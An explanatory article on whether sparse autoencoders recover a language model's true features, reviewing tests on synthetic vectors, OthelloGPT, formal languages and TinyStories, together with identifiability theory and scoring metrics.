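# Testing whether sparse autoencoders recover true features, using OthelloGPT, TinyStories and other toy domains

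## Why the output of a sparse autoencoder is hard to check

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few parts from a long list. Researchers hope that each part corresponds to something the larger network has detected in its input, such as French text or a mention of a dog. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a trained network computes internally. They adapt sparse dictionary learning, which neuroscientists applied to natural images in the 1990s.

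The output of a sparse autoencoder is hard to check because nobody has a list of the things a large language model represents. Several research groups have therefore turned to small domains where at least part of the answer is known beforehand: artificial vectors, board games, invented grammars and children's stories. How much a success or failure in these domains proves depends on what the researchers knew in advance, which varies a good deal between domains.

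### Features and superposition

Most language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. For each token it keeps a vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the update in simplified form as

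$$r_{\ell+1}(t) = r_\ell(t) + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(r_\ell)_t + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(r_\ell(t)),$$

where $r_\ell(t)$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. The attention term brings in information from other positions, and the MLP term is a small network that transforms the vector at its own position. Because every layer communicates through this one vector, it is a natural place to look for what the model has worked out so far.

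A feature is loosely a property of the input that the model itself represents, but the term is hard to define strictly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions. If any function of the input counts as a feature, then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat", which seems wrong. If only properties that people understand count, the definition leaves out, for example, a chemical regularity that a protein-folding model has learned but no chemist has named. The paper tentatively adopts the third definition, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but acknowledges that it is slightly circular.

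Most researchers also assume that features are directions. Under this linear representation hypothesis, feature $i$ has a direction $w_i$ and a value $f_i$ on each input, and the activation vector $h$ is approximately $\sum_i f_i w_i$. The directions need not line up with the vector's coordinates. In the residual stream there is no reason to expect them to, because one could rotate every vector in the stream, build the reverse rotation into the weights that read it, and get a model with the same outputs but different coordinates. Reading the stream one coordinate at a time is therefore unlikely to reveal much.

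Finding the directions would still be fairly easy if there were no more of them than dimensions. Elhage and colleagues argued that networks store more, which they called superposition. A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $m$. Features stored along directions that are not exactly perpendicular interfere with each other. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of five features in a plane, with directions 72 degrees apart. If two neighbours are both active at strength 1, projecting the activation onto one of their directions gives $1 + \cos 72^\circ \approx 1.31$ instead of 1. Interference matters little when only a few features are active at a time, because interfering features are then rarely active together and a nonlinear step can filter out the smaller errors.

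Sparsity also helps researchers interpret a model. If every activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a large set, then researchers might recover that set by searching for sums of a few directions that reconstruct the vectors.

### What an SAE computes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) suppose that each activation vector is a sparse combination of unknown ground-truth vectors $g_j$. The SAE should learn a set of vectors in which every $g_j$ has a close match. We could check whether it had done so if we knew the vectors $g_j$.

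The standard architecture has one hidden layer, normally several times wider than the activation vector $x$ that it takes in:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\, f(x) + b_d .$$

The encoder matrix $W_e$ and the bias $b_e$ produce one number per hidden unit, and the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. Each hidden unit is called a latent, and $f_i(x)$ is the activation of latent $i$. The decoder multiplies each activation by the latent's decoder direction, which is a column of $W_d$, and adds the results and the bias $b_d$ to form the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The decoder directions together make up the dictionary. Much of the literature also calls latents "features", which is unfortunate because whether a given latent corresponds to a feature of the model is what needs testing.

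Training minimises, on average over a large set of activation vectors,

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_1 .$$

Minimizing the squared distance between $x$ and its reconstruction keeps the reconstruction accurate. The L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latent activations, makes the activations sparse, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the squared distance. Each column of $W_d$ must have length 1. Otherwise training could keep lowering the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by repeatedly doubling a column and halving the matching activation.

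Zhao uses an example with two coordinates to explain what sparsity contributes. If both are active on every input, rotating them into any other pair of axes in the same plane leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so nothing identifies one pair as correct. If inputs tend to activate one coordinate at a time, almost any rotation makes both active at once, so the original axes can be identified as the sparse ones. Ideally the penalty would count active latents, but a count has no useful gradient for training, so the L1 sum replaces it. The L1 penalty also causes shrinkage, which means it pushes activations below the values that would give the best reconstruction.

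Later designs change one piece or another of this recipe:

- A TopK SAE drops the L1 penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest latent activations on each input.
- A BatchTopK SAE applies the same limit to a whole batch, so that some inputs can use more latents than others.
- A Gated SAE decides whether a latent is on separately from how strongly it is on, which counters shrinkage.
- A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and zeroes any activation below it.
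- A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries together, requiring a small first group of latents to rebuild the activation alone before larger groups add detail.

### How researchers score a dictionary

Some measures need no knowledge of the true features. Reconstruction error is one. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input, so a lower L0 means a sparser dictionary. Loss recovered tests whether the model can still do its job when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. With $H$ for the model's cross-entropy, its average penalty for wrong predictions of the next token, the definition in Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, is

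$$\frac{H_{\text{SAE}} - H_{0}}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_{0}},$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ belongs to the intact model, $H_{\text{SAE}}$ to the model running on reconstructions and $H_0$ to the model with those activations set to zero. If the three losses are 3.0, 3.2 and 8.0, loss recovered is 0.96. Zeroing the activations is a drastic baseline, though, and 0.96 of the distance from it can still leave a noticeable drop in ability.

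Other measures need labeled inputs, for which researchers already know whether some property holds. Suppose a latent seems to detect the property "there is a knight on f3" in a chess game. The knight is there in 200 of 1,000 positions, and the latent is active in 100, of which 95 have the knight. Precision is the share of the latent's activations that are correct, here 0.95. Recall is the share of positions with the knight in which the latent is active, here 95 out of 200, or 0.475. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here about 0.63, and is high only if both are. Two scores designed for board games, coverage and board reconstruction, build on F1.

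Calling a latent "active" requires a threshold, but computing AUROC does not. AUROC is the probability that the latent's activation is higher on a randomly chosen positive case than on a randomly chosen negative one, so chance level is 0.5. It can make a latent look better than it is when the property is rare. If 10 of 10,000 cases are positive, and the latent's activation on all ten is higher than on 99 per cent of the negatives, its AUROC is at least 0.99. But any threshold low enough to include all ten positives may also include about a hundred negatives, giving a precision of about 9 per cent.

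Researchers often compare an SAE with a linear probe, a linear classifier that they train with labels to read a known property from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there in linear form, which gives a rough ceiling for what an SAE could have found, but it does not show that the model uses the information. A poor probe score is only weak evidence that the information is absent. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two features stored in a single dimension. Each is on with a small probability, independently of the other, and the network stores their difference: $+1$ if only the first is on, $-1$ if only the second is, and 0 if neither or both are. A decoder with a ReLU errs only when both features are on, so it accounts for nearly all of their variation when both are rare. The best linear readout accounts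 for exactly half, however rare they become.

### Why two dictionaries can fit the same data

An SAE with low error, low L0 and high loss recovered provides a compact substitute for the model's activations, but its latents may not be the model's features. Shi and colleagues distinguish functional substitution, where the model behaves the same on the reconstruction, from identification, where the SAE recovers the correct feature directions up to order, sign and scale. Substitution would imply identification only if exactly one sparse dictionary could fit the data, which is not guaranteed in general.

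A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations perfectly without recovering the true features, for example when two features always occur together. Suppose a model has a yes-or-no feature for "the story has a wizard" and another for "the story has a wand", with perpendicular directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ of length 1, and it processes stories in which neither ever appears without the other. Ignoring other features, the activation vector is $w_1 + w_2$ in stories with wizards and zero elsewhere. The correct dictionary has a latent for each direction, and both are active at strength 1 in the wizard stories. Another dictionary has a single latent, which points halfway between $w_1$ and $w_2$ and is active at strength $\sqrt{2}$ in the same stories. Both dictionaries reconstruct every vector perfectly, but the L1 penalty on a wizard story is $2\lambda$ for the correct dictionary and about $1.41\lambda$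 for the other, so the incorrect dictionary has the lower training loss.

The wrong dictionary is therefore sparser than the true one and equal on every other measure. More data of the same kind would not help, because $w_1$ never appears alone. Zhao states more generally that if two true features always co-occur in the data, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without additional assumptions. If the strengths of the two features varied independently, one latent could no longer reconstruct the data. But as long as neither strength came close to zero, the standard SAE's L1 penalty would still be lower for two directions tilted towards each other than for the true ones. The lost distinction may still matter to the model, because a later layer might respond to wands alone. The merged latent would then misdescribe the model on a story in which a child finds a wand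 in the grass.

Perfect co-occurrence is an extreme case, but *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives a broader rule from the same loss. In an optimal dictionary, no latent activates only when another latent is active. The correct pair of latents for the wizard and the wand breaks this rule. So would separate latents for "animal" and "dog", since every dog is an animal. The rule therefore helps explain absorption, in which the latent for a general feature fails to activate on special cases. Dorrell worries that researchers may mistake such a distortion for a fact about the network. His analysis covers an idealised problem in which latent activations can take any non-negative values. A real SAE must compute them with a single linear map and a ReLU, which adds further constraints.

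Other theorems, known as identifiability results, give conditions under which the true features can be recovered. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls an SAE identifiable if perfect reconstruction of the activations implies perfect recovery of the true features, apart from their order and some unused latents. Its theorems guarantee full recovery for features that are extremely sparse and do not overlap. *Position* (2025), a paper on whether separate training runs arrive at the same dictionary, names two conditions that the classical results usually need. The feature values must be varied enough to span the possibilities, and the true directions must satisfy a structural condition, such as one that rules out certain dependencies among small groups of them. The wizard and wand example does not meet the first condition. For a large language model, nobody can verify either condition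 without already knowing the features, and according to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is poorly understood whether the dictionaries that SAEs learn meet such conditions at all.

### What researchers know in each test domain

If theory cannot certify an SAE on a real model, researchers can still test SAEs in settings where they know part of the answer. Ground truth is what they know independently of the SAE, and the term covers quite different kinds of knowledge.

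| Domain | Known beforehand | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic vectors | The direction of every feature and its value on every input | Nothing about the data |
| Othello and chess | The full position after every move | Which properties of the position the model represents, and along which directions |
| Formal languages | The rules behind every string, and so its structure at each symbol | How the model keeps track of that structure |
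| TinyStories | A simple vocabulary and simple plots, which suggest likely features | The complete set of features and all the directions |

In tests on synthetic vectors, researchers choose a set of directions to serve as the features, decide how often each is active, add up the active ones and train an SAE on the sums. If the SAE misses one of these directions, it has clearly made an error. These tests are the least realistic of all, because no trained network produced the vectors. The vectors are sparse linear sums by construction, which is also what an SAE assumes about its data. Failure under these conditions is therefore cause for concern, but success shows only that the SAE works when the assumption holds, and whether the activations of a language model satisfy it remains an open question. The vectors also lack correlations and hierarchies among features unless researchers include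 them.

With board games, researchers can test sparse autoencoders on a trained network. OthelloGPT is a transformer that learned to predict moves from transcripts of Othello games, without receiving the board as input. Anyone who knows the rules can replay a transcript and work out what is on each square. Karvonen and colleagues place such models between toy data and natural language, which seems fair because the activations come from real training, but the game is closed, small and unambiguous.

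In these toy domains, researchers know the state of the world but not which features the model uses to represent it. A model might represent "black disc on c4" and "white disc on c4", or it might represent "disc of the player to move on c4" and "disc of the opponent on c4". Given whose turn it is, either description can be derived from the other, so both capture the same board, but they call for different latents. The model might also have features for whole patterns of discs and none for single squares. When an SAE lacks a latent for a square, the SAE may have missed a feature, or the model may never have had one. Researchers also choose which properties to look for, so a good SAE can score lower for finding a feature that is not on their list.

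Formal languages are sets of strings that follow explicit rules. A simple one consists of correctly nested brackets of several kinds. At every symbol, one can state how many brackets are open and which kind must close next. The designer writes the rules and so can adjust the number of symbols and the depth of nesting, unlike in chess. However, the strings have no meaning, and they follow a few exact regularities rather than the many loose ones found in ordinary language. Here too, what the network represents may differ from the rules that produced the data. A network can predict brackets well by counting, or by a shortcut that works up to the lengths it saw in training, without representing the grammar's categories internally.

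TinyStories is a collection of short, machine-written stories that use words a young child would understand. Of the four domains, it is closest to the text on which large models train, and a model small enough to study in detail can learn to write such stories fluently. Some features are easy to guess, such as a character's name or the start of dialogue, and researchers can check whether a latent that seems to detect dialogue does so precisely. But there is no complete list of what a model of these stories might represent. Researchers can therefore estimate precision for each latent and recall for each property they thought to label, but they can't measure what share of the model's features the dictionary has missed. The same limit applies to large language models.

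## Recovery of features planted in synthetic data

Researchers can check a sparse autoencoder (SAE) against a complete list of the true features only when they use synthetic vectors. SAEs did well in an early test in December 2022 but badly in several tests in 2026, although one type of SAE passed a test that three others failed. The tests differ in how crowded the features are, how often each one is active, and how the researchers trained and scored the SAE, so comparing their results takes some care.

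### How the test works

Researchers begin by drawing $N$ random directions $w_1, \dots, w_N$ of length 1 in a space of $n$ dimensions. They choose $N$ larger than $n$, so the features are in superposition. Each training vector is then a sum,

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{N} b_i\, c_i\, w_i ,$$

in which $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active on that sample and 0 if it is not, and $c_i$ is the strength of the activation. The SAE trains on a large number of these sums and never receives the directions, the $b_i$ or the $c_i$.

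After training, the researchers compare every true direction with every decoder direction $d_j$. Their measure is the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For each true feature they keep the highest cosine that any latent reaches. Averaging these gives the mean max cosine similarity,

$$\mathrm{MMCS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \cos(w_i, d_j).$$

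Alternatively, they set a threshold and count the features whose best cosine exceeds it.

The two scores can give different impressions. Suppose there are two perpendicular features, and the SAE has one latent close to the first feature, with a cosine of 0.98, and another halfway between the two features. The best cosine for the second feature is then 0.71. The mean is 0.84, which suggests near success, but only one of the two features is recovered at a threshold of 0.9. Under both scores, the same latent can also count as the match for several features. The merged latent for wizards and wands in the earlier example has a cosine of 0.71 with both features, so it would give a mean of 0.71 by itself. Some researchers therefore require a one-to-one matching.

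Interpreting a cosine also requires knowing its chance level. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.1 in absolute value. But in a dictionary of 3,200 such directions, the best match for a given feature has a cosine of about 0.34, so an untrained SAE of that size would have an MMCS of roughly 0.34. With 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, the chance level is only about 0.19. An MMCS of 0.5 is therefore less impressive in the first case.

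### An early success

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published an early version of the test in December 2022, in an interim report from Conjecture, an AI safety company. They planted 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active per sample on average. To make the data more like real activations, they made some features more common than others and correlated them, so that when one feature was active, certain others were more likely to be active too. They trained a standard SAE with an L1 penalty and scored it by MMCS.

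The SAE recovered nearly all of the planted features. This slightly surprised the researchers, who had thought it might well find other directions that reconstructed the data. Recovery worked for penalties between about 0.03 and 0.3, a fairly wide range, but with a weaker penalty the SAE could reach a low reconstruction error while matching the features poorly. The dictionary had to be at least as large as the set of features, and sizes up to eight times as large still worked well if the penalty grew too.

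On a real model nobody can compute the MMCS with the true features, so the Conjecture researchers looked for signs of recovery that don't require knowing those features. The first was the point at which latents that never activate begin to appear, which in their data happened when the dictionary was too large or the penalty too strong. The second was a range of penalties over which the loss hardly changed. The third was agreement between dictionaries of different sizes, which they reasoned were unlikely to be wrong in the same way. When they applied the same method to a small language model, the results differed enough from the synthetic ones that they called for further experiments before drawing conclusions.

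### Good reconstruction without recovery

The 2022 test had two features per dimension. SAEs for language models often have 32 or more latents per dimension, and Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) argued in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that synthetic tests should be equally demanding. They planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. This gave the SAEs an advantage they never have on a real model, where the right size and sparsity are unknown. The features were also independent of each other.

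The experiment had two settings. In the constant setting, every feature was active on 0.625 per cent of samples. In the variable setting, frequencies ranged from about one sample in 16 to about one in 316,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, which imitates the many rare latents that researchers find in language models. The researchers measured reconstruction with explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average vector.

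In the constant setting, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. In the variable setting, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

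A rough calculation shows how an SAE can explain two thirds of the variance with the wrong directions. Among 3,200 random directions unrelated to the features, the best has a cosine of about 0.34 with any given vector, so subtracting the vector's projection onto it removes about $0.34^2$, or 12 per cent, of the squared length. If every further step removes a similar share, 20 steps leave $0.88^{20}$, or about 8 per cent. An SAE picks its latents all at once and will do worse than this step-by-step search. But in a space this small, an explained variance of 0.67 with 20 active latents is very weak evidence that the dictionary contains the true features.

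In the variable setting, feature frequency explains much of the rest. The most common 9 per cent of features produce about 59 per cent of all activations, so an SAE that finds only those features already covers most of the activations it must reconstruct. A feature that is active once in 100,000 samples contributes almost nothing to the average error, so there is little training pressure to give it a latent.

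TopK succeeded in the constant setting, so the data evidently contained enough information to identify the features. BatchTopK differs from TopK only in sharing its budget of active latents across a batch, yet it went from nearly complete recovery to nearly none. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on each sample leaves training less room to settle on alternative solutions. That is plausible, but testing it would require varying the strictness of the limit gradually, for example by changing BatchTopK's batch size.

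### Features with correlations and hierarchy

Real features are unlikely to be independent. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger benchmark that includes several kinds of dependence. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of about 34 active at once. It arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, where a feature can be active only if its parent is, as "dog" implies "animal". Features with the same parent exclude each other, as "dog" and "bird" do for a single animal, and a child is stronger when its parent is stronger. Weaker random correlations link features beyond the trees, and feature frequencies decrease gradually from common to rare.

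The benchmark's standard SAE has 4,096 latents, so at most a quarter of the features could have their own latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this deliberately because they believe that SAEs for language models are always narrower than the true set of features. The benchmark tests whether each latent corresponds cleanly to one feature or mixes several together to reduce the error, which the squared-error loss encourages when latents are scarce.

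The researchers scored recovery by matching each latent to its nearest feature and computing the latent's F1 as a detector of that feature. The best design, a Matryoshka SAE, reached a mean F1 of about 0.88, while linear probes for the 4,096 most common features reached 0.974. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because the researchers used labels to pick the best threshold for each probe but counted a latent as active whenever its value was above zero. Some of the gap may therefore come from weak false activations that a higher threshold would remove. Allowing more latents to be active raised recall and lowered precision.

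Reconstruction was again a poor guide to how well an SAE recovered the true features. The Matryoshka SAE had the best latents despite low explained variance, while a design based on matching pursuit had the highest explained variance and poor latents. Like the step-by-step search above, matching pursuit picks the latent that best fits the vector, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more, and the other designs explained less of the variance. The matching pursuit design explained more, but its latents matched the true features less well.

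They think matching pursuit overfits the accidental overlaps between features. The amount of overlap expected by chance supports this interpretation. Among 4,096 random directions, the one closest to a given vector has a cosine of about 0.22 with it in 256 dimensions, but only about 0.09 in 1,536, so a search through the dictionary can exploit much more accidental overlap in the smaller space. A more powerful way of choosing latents can therefore make an SAE worse at finding features, at least when the SAE is trained only to reduce reconstruction error.

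Correlations between features had a milder effect. When the researchers strengthened them, most of the designs explained more variance but their F1 fell slightly, which fits earlier evidence that SAEs mix correlated features into one latent.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on this benchmark, with 20 or 100 active latents. TopK had the highest MMCS, at 0.64 and 0.83, and Matryoshka the lowest, at 0.31 and 0.38. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a conflicting ranking, in which Matryoshka matched the true directions better than BatchTopK and JumpReLU did. The two teams used different scores and training recipes. For instance, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had modified the part of the Matryoshka loss that revives inactive latents, which helped most when few latents were active. Results like these depend on the training recipe as well as the design, so it is risky to attribute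 them to the design alone.

### A solution that is neither correct nor merged

The wizard-and-wand example suggests that SAEs fail by merging features that occur together. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested this directly, following an experiment that a research agenda called MAIS had specified in detail. He planted 256 features in 64 dimensions, with up to eight active on average and strengths between 1 and 2. He grouped the features into 128 pairs and nested a chosen fraction of the pairs, so that the child feature was active only when its parent was. The set-up resembles the toy model of nested features used in the work that introduced Matryoshka SAEs.

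Plascencia trained 200 standard SAEs with an L1 penalty, 20 from different starting points for each of ten combinations of nesting, penalty and dictionary size. By strict criteria, he found no full recoveries and no merges. A run counted as a full recovery only if each of the 256 features had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. A merge required a latent almost exactly aligned with a combination of two features but not close to either.

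Plascencia instead found what he calls a diffuse phase. Reconstruction was almost perfect, but the median best cosine was mostly between 0.5 and 0.7. Chance level for 256 latents in 64 dimensions is about 0.34, so training had moved the latents towards the features without bringing them close. Of the 51,200 features planted across all runs, 215 had a latent that met the 0.95 standard. Doubling the training time for one combination changed almost nothing. Switching to the small random batches that most researchers use also changed almost nothing, but it sped up training enough for him to cover all 165 combinations in the original plan with 3,300 further runs. None of these runs produced a full recovery or a merge, although a third of them used only 128 latents and so could not have recovered all 256 features.

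Nesting made little difference to recovery, even when every feature belonged to a nested pair. But Plascencia's procedure also made nested children rarer, which could have hidden an effect. Doubling the dictionary from 256 to 512 latents helped more, raising the share of matched features from 0.1 to 3.6 per cent in the one comparison he made.

Between 23 and 48 per cent of latents were active on an average sample, which is at least 75 latents in a space of 64 dimensions. An SAE with that many active latents can reconstruct any vector exactly without learning the true features. It only needs two latents for each coordinate axis, one for each direction, and about half of these will be active on any sample.

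A rough calculation suggests that the loss itself favoured such solutions at the penalties Plascencia used. Without nesting, the activations on an average sample sum to about 12 for the true features and about 28 for the dictionary of axes and opposites. The L1 penalty is therefore lower for the true features, but only by about $0.01 \times 16 = 0.16$ even at the strongest setting, 0.01. An SAE that reconstructed nothing would have a loss of about 9.3, half the squared length of an average sample. The true dictionary therefore has the lower loss only if its reconstruction error stays below about 2 per cent of that figure. This is hard to achieve with an encoder made of one linear map and a ReLU, because the other active features shift its estimate of any one feature's strength by about 0.5, and the true strengths are only 1 to 2.

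If this is right, the SAEs may have been close to the best solution for their loss, and a stronger penalty might have changed the outcome. The Conjecture test succeeded with penalties from 0.03 upwards, though the two losses may not use the same scale. But the match with the true features was best at a penalty of 0.003 and got worse at 0.01, which is some evidence against a stronger penalty helping. Plascencia thinks the decline may be due to shrinkage. The obvious next step would be to try penalties well above 0.01.

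### A matching direction that never activates

All of these scores except F1 depend only on the decoder. But the encoder determines when a latent is active, so a latent could point in exactly the right direction and still not respond to its feature. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, looked for such cases in a small network of the kind that Elhage and colleagues introduced. The network compresses 32 sparse inputs into 8 dimensions and then reconstructs them. It learned to represent only the 22 most important inputs. Training determined the feature directions, unlike in the other tests, but Bal could read them from the weights.

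He trained SAEs with 128 latents on the compressed vectors. A TopK SAE with four active latents found all 22 features at a threshold of 0.9, in each of three runs. With 13 active latents it found only 11 per cent of them on average, although its reconstruction error was about 34 times smaller. An SAE with an L1 penalty and about four active latents found 77 per cent.

Next, Bal presented each feature alone in 500 samples and checked whether its best-matching latent was active. He also set that latent to zero and measured the effect on the network's output. In the SAE with 13 active latents, 17 of the 22 matched latents were never active for their feature, so zeroing them had no effect. The paper identifies only one of these 17 as having a cosine above 0.9, so most of them were bad matches. The abstract is therefore misleading when it describes this 77 per cent as features that had passed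 the recovery threshold. When Bal repeated the experiment with settings that made the computation reproducible, the same kind of SAE recovered 18 features, of which 3 had inactive latents. The size of the change suggests that neither figure is a stable estimate.

In the repeat run, the SAE with four active latents recovered all 22 features, but two of the matched latents were never active for their features, despite cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998. This happened because the network had stored some features in opposite directions along one line. Features 1 and 8, for example, had a cosine of $-0.9998$ with each other. The SAE had a latent pointing along feature 1, and because Bal ignored the sign of the cosine, this latent also counted as an almost perfect match for feature 8. With the ReLU, however, the latent could respond only to feature 1.

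A score that keeps the sign, such as the MMCS above, would have avoided this mistake. Ignoring the sign can also hide another latent that points the right way but matches slightly less closely, so an inactive match does not prove that the SAE has no working latent for the feature. Bal's results are still a useful warning, because inactive latents can affect the output. When he forced the latent to a negative value, the output for feature 8 rose about 310 times as much as the other outputs moved on average. Someone could therefore steer the network towards feature 8 with a latent that is no use for detecting it.

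### What theory guarantees

Suppose the true directions are already known, and the only task is to find which features are active in a vector $x$. If two different sets of at most $k$ features could produce the same $x$, subtracting one sum from the other would give a combination of at most $2k$ features that equals zero. Any $n$ random directions in $n$ dimensions are linearly independent, so this is impossible when $2k \le n$. The answer is therefore unique with 20 active features in 100 dimensions, or 8 in 64.

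Even a unique answer can be hard to find, because there are far too many sets of 20 features to try them all. The standard shortcut is to look for the exact reconstruction with the smallest L1 sum. The Conjecture report cites a textbook proof by John Wright and Yi Ma that this can recover sparse combinations, but it works only if the features are sparse enough for the space. A common rule of thumb is that recovering $k$ active features out of $N$ takes about $2k \ln(N/k)$ dimensions. By this rule, the 2022 test needs 46 dimensions and has 256, Plascencia's design needs 55 and has 64, and the design of Korznikov and colleagues needs about 200 but has only 100. By this estimate, the shortcut would often fail to identify the active features in Korznikov and colleagues' data even if it had the correct dictionary.

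An SAE must also learn the directions, which is harder. Korznikov and colleagues note that dictionary learning is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every instance in reasonable time, and that under weak assumptions more than one dictionary can fit the data. They regard the gap between reconstruction and recovery as expected from classical theory. The identifiability results described earlier assume conditions that not all of these tests meet. For example, nested pairs and family trees limit how much the feature values vary, because a child never appears without its parent. In SynthSAEBench, the dictionary is also too small to hold every feature. A theorem that assumes unlimited data also gives little assurance that an SAE will recover a feature that appears once in 316,000 samples.

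Theorems about the best possible dictionary, like Dorrell's, also leave out the encoder and the training process. For two nested features, the MAIS agenda proves that the best dictionary has one latent for the parent and one for the parent and child combined. Yet Plascencia observed no such merges when he trained SAEs on 256 features. He does not conclude that training missed the optimum, since the optimum may differ when there are many features. But his results show that a theorem about ideal dictionaries may not predict what trained SAEs learn.

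### Whether crowding explains the failures

Crowding may explain the negative results, which come from tests with more features per dimension than the 2022 test. But the number of features per dimension is a poor measure of crowding. Two more informative measures are the typical absolute cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbour, and the interference when an encoder projects a vector onto one feature's direction. If $k$ features of similar strength are active in $n$ dimensions, the others shift the projection by roughly $\sqrt{k/n}$ of that strength.

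| Test | Features and dimensions | Average number active | Cosine with nearest neighbour | Interference | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | 512 in 256 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.14 | Nearly all features recovered |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 in 768 | 34 | 0.15 | 0.21 | F1 up to 0.88, with too few latents for full recovery |
| Plascencia | 256 in 64 | up to 8 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.4 per cent of features matched |
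| Korznikov and colleagues, constant setting | 3,200 in 100 | 20 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 99.9 per cent with TopK, almost none with three other designs |

SynthSAEBench has 21 features per dimension in 768 dimensions, while Plascencia's test has four per dimension in 64. Neighbouring features still overlap much less in SynthSAEBench because it has more dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that a feature's overlap with its nearest neighbour is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{\ln N / n}$, where $N$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of dimensions, so adding dimensions reduces overlap much faster than adding features increases it. By their calculation, even ten trillion features in 6,000 dimensions would typically have a nearest-neighbour cosine below 0.1.

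This weakens the argument for planting 32 features per dimension in a space of 100 dimensions. The ratio matches common practice, but it makes features overlap more in 100 dimensions than in a large model. In 2,304 dimensions, the width of the residual stream in the language model Gemma 2 2B, the same ratio would give a nearest-neighbour cosine of about 0.09, a quarter of the value in the synthetic test. By this measure, the two worst results come from harsher conditions than those in a large model. Interference, however, depends on how many features are active at once, and nobody knows that number for a language model. With 20 active features in 2,304 dimensions, interference would be about 0.09, but with 500 it would be 0.47, slightly more than in the synthetic test.

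Crowding is probably a large part of the explanation, but it cannot be all of it. TopK recovered nearly every feature in the most crowded test, and its recovery fell to 43 per cent when the researchers changed only how often the features occurred. The four tests also differ in architecture, penalty, dictionary size and scoring, so the table cannot isolate the effect of any one quantity. To do that, researchers would need to use the same training recipe throughout, tune the penalty for each case, and separately vary the number of dimensions, the number of features and the number active at once.

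## The known board in OthelloGPT and how a dictionary is scored against it

Synthetic vectors come with a complete list of features, but no trained network produced them. OthelloGPT is a trained network, and researchers know the state of the board but have no list of the model's features. Before they can use the board to score a sparse autoencoder (SAE), they need evidence that the model represents the board, and they need to know how it does so.

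### The game and the model

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each disc is black on one side and white on the other. Two black and two white discs start on the four central squares, and black moves first. Each new disc must trap one or more opposing discs in an unbroken straight line between it and another of the player's own discs. The player then turns over the trapped discs. A player with no legal move passes. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins.

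A transcript of the moves directly shows which squares are occupied, because discs never leave the board, but not which colour is on each square, because a disc may turn over many times.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained the model that most later work uses. It has eight layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. They generated 20 million games by choosing legal moves at random, and the model received only the moves, with one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. It had no information about the rules or which squares are neighbours.

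Training reduced the share of positions in which the model's top prediction was illegal from 93 per cent to 0.01 per cent. Memorisation can't explain this, because a copy trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent. The model is less reliable over whole games. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) sampled 1,000 games from its predictions, and 885 were legal throughout.

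Li and colleagues also trained a version on about 112,000 tournament games, and its top prediction was an illegal move about 5 per cent of the time. According to Cao and colleagues, later work found that this version can treat a move as legal after one opening and as illegal after another, even when both openings lead to the same board. The version trained on random games is therefore the better test case for SAEs.

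### Reading the board from the activations

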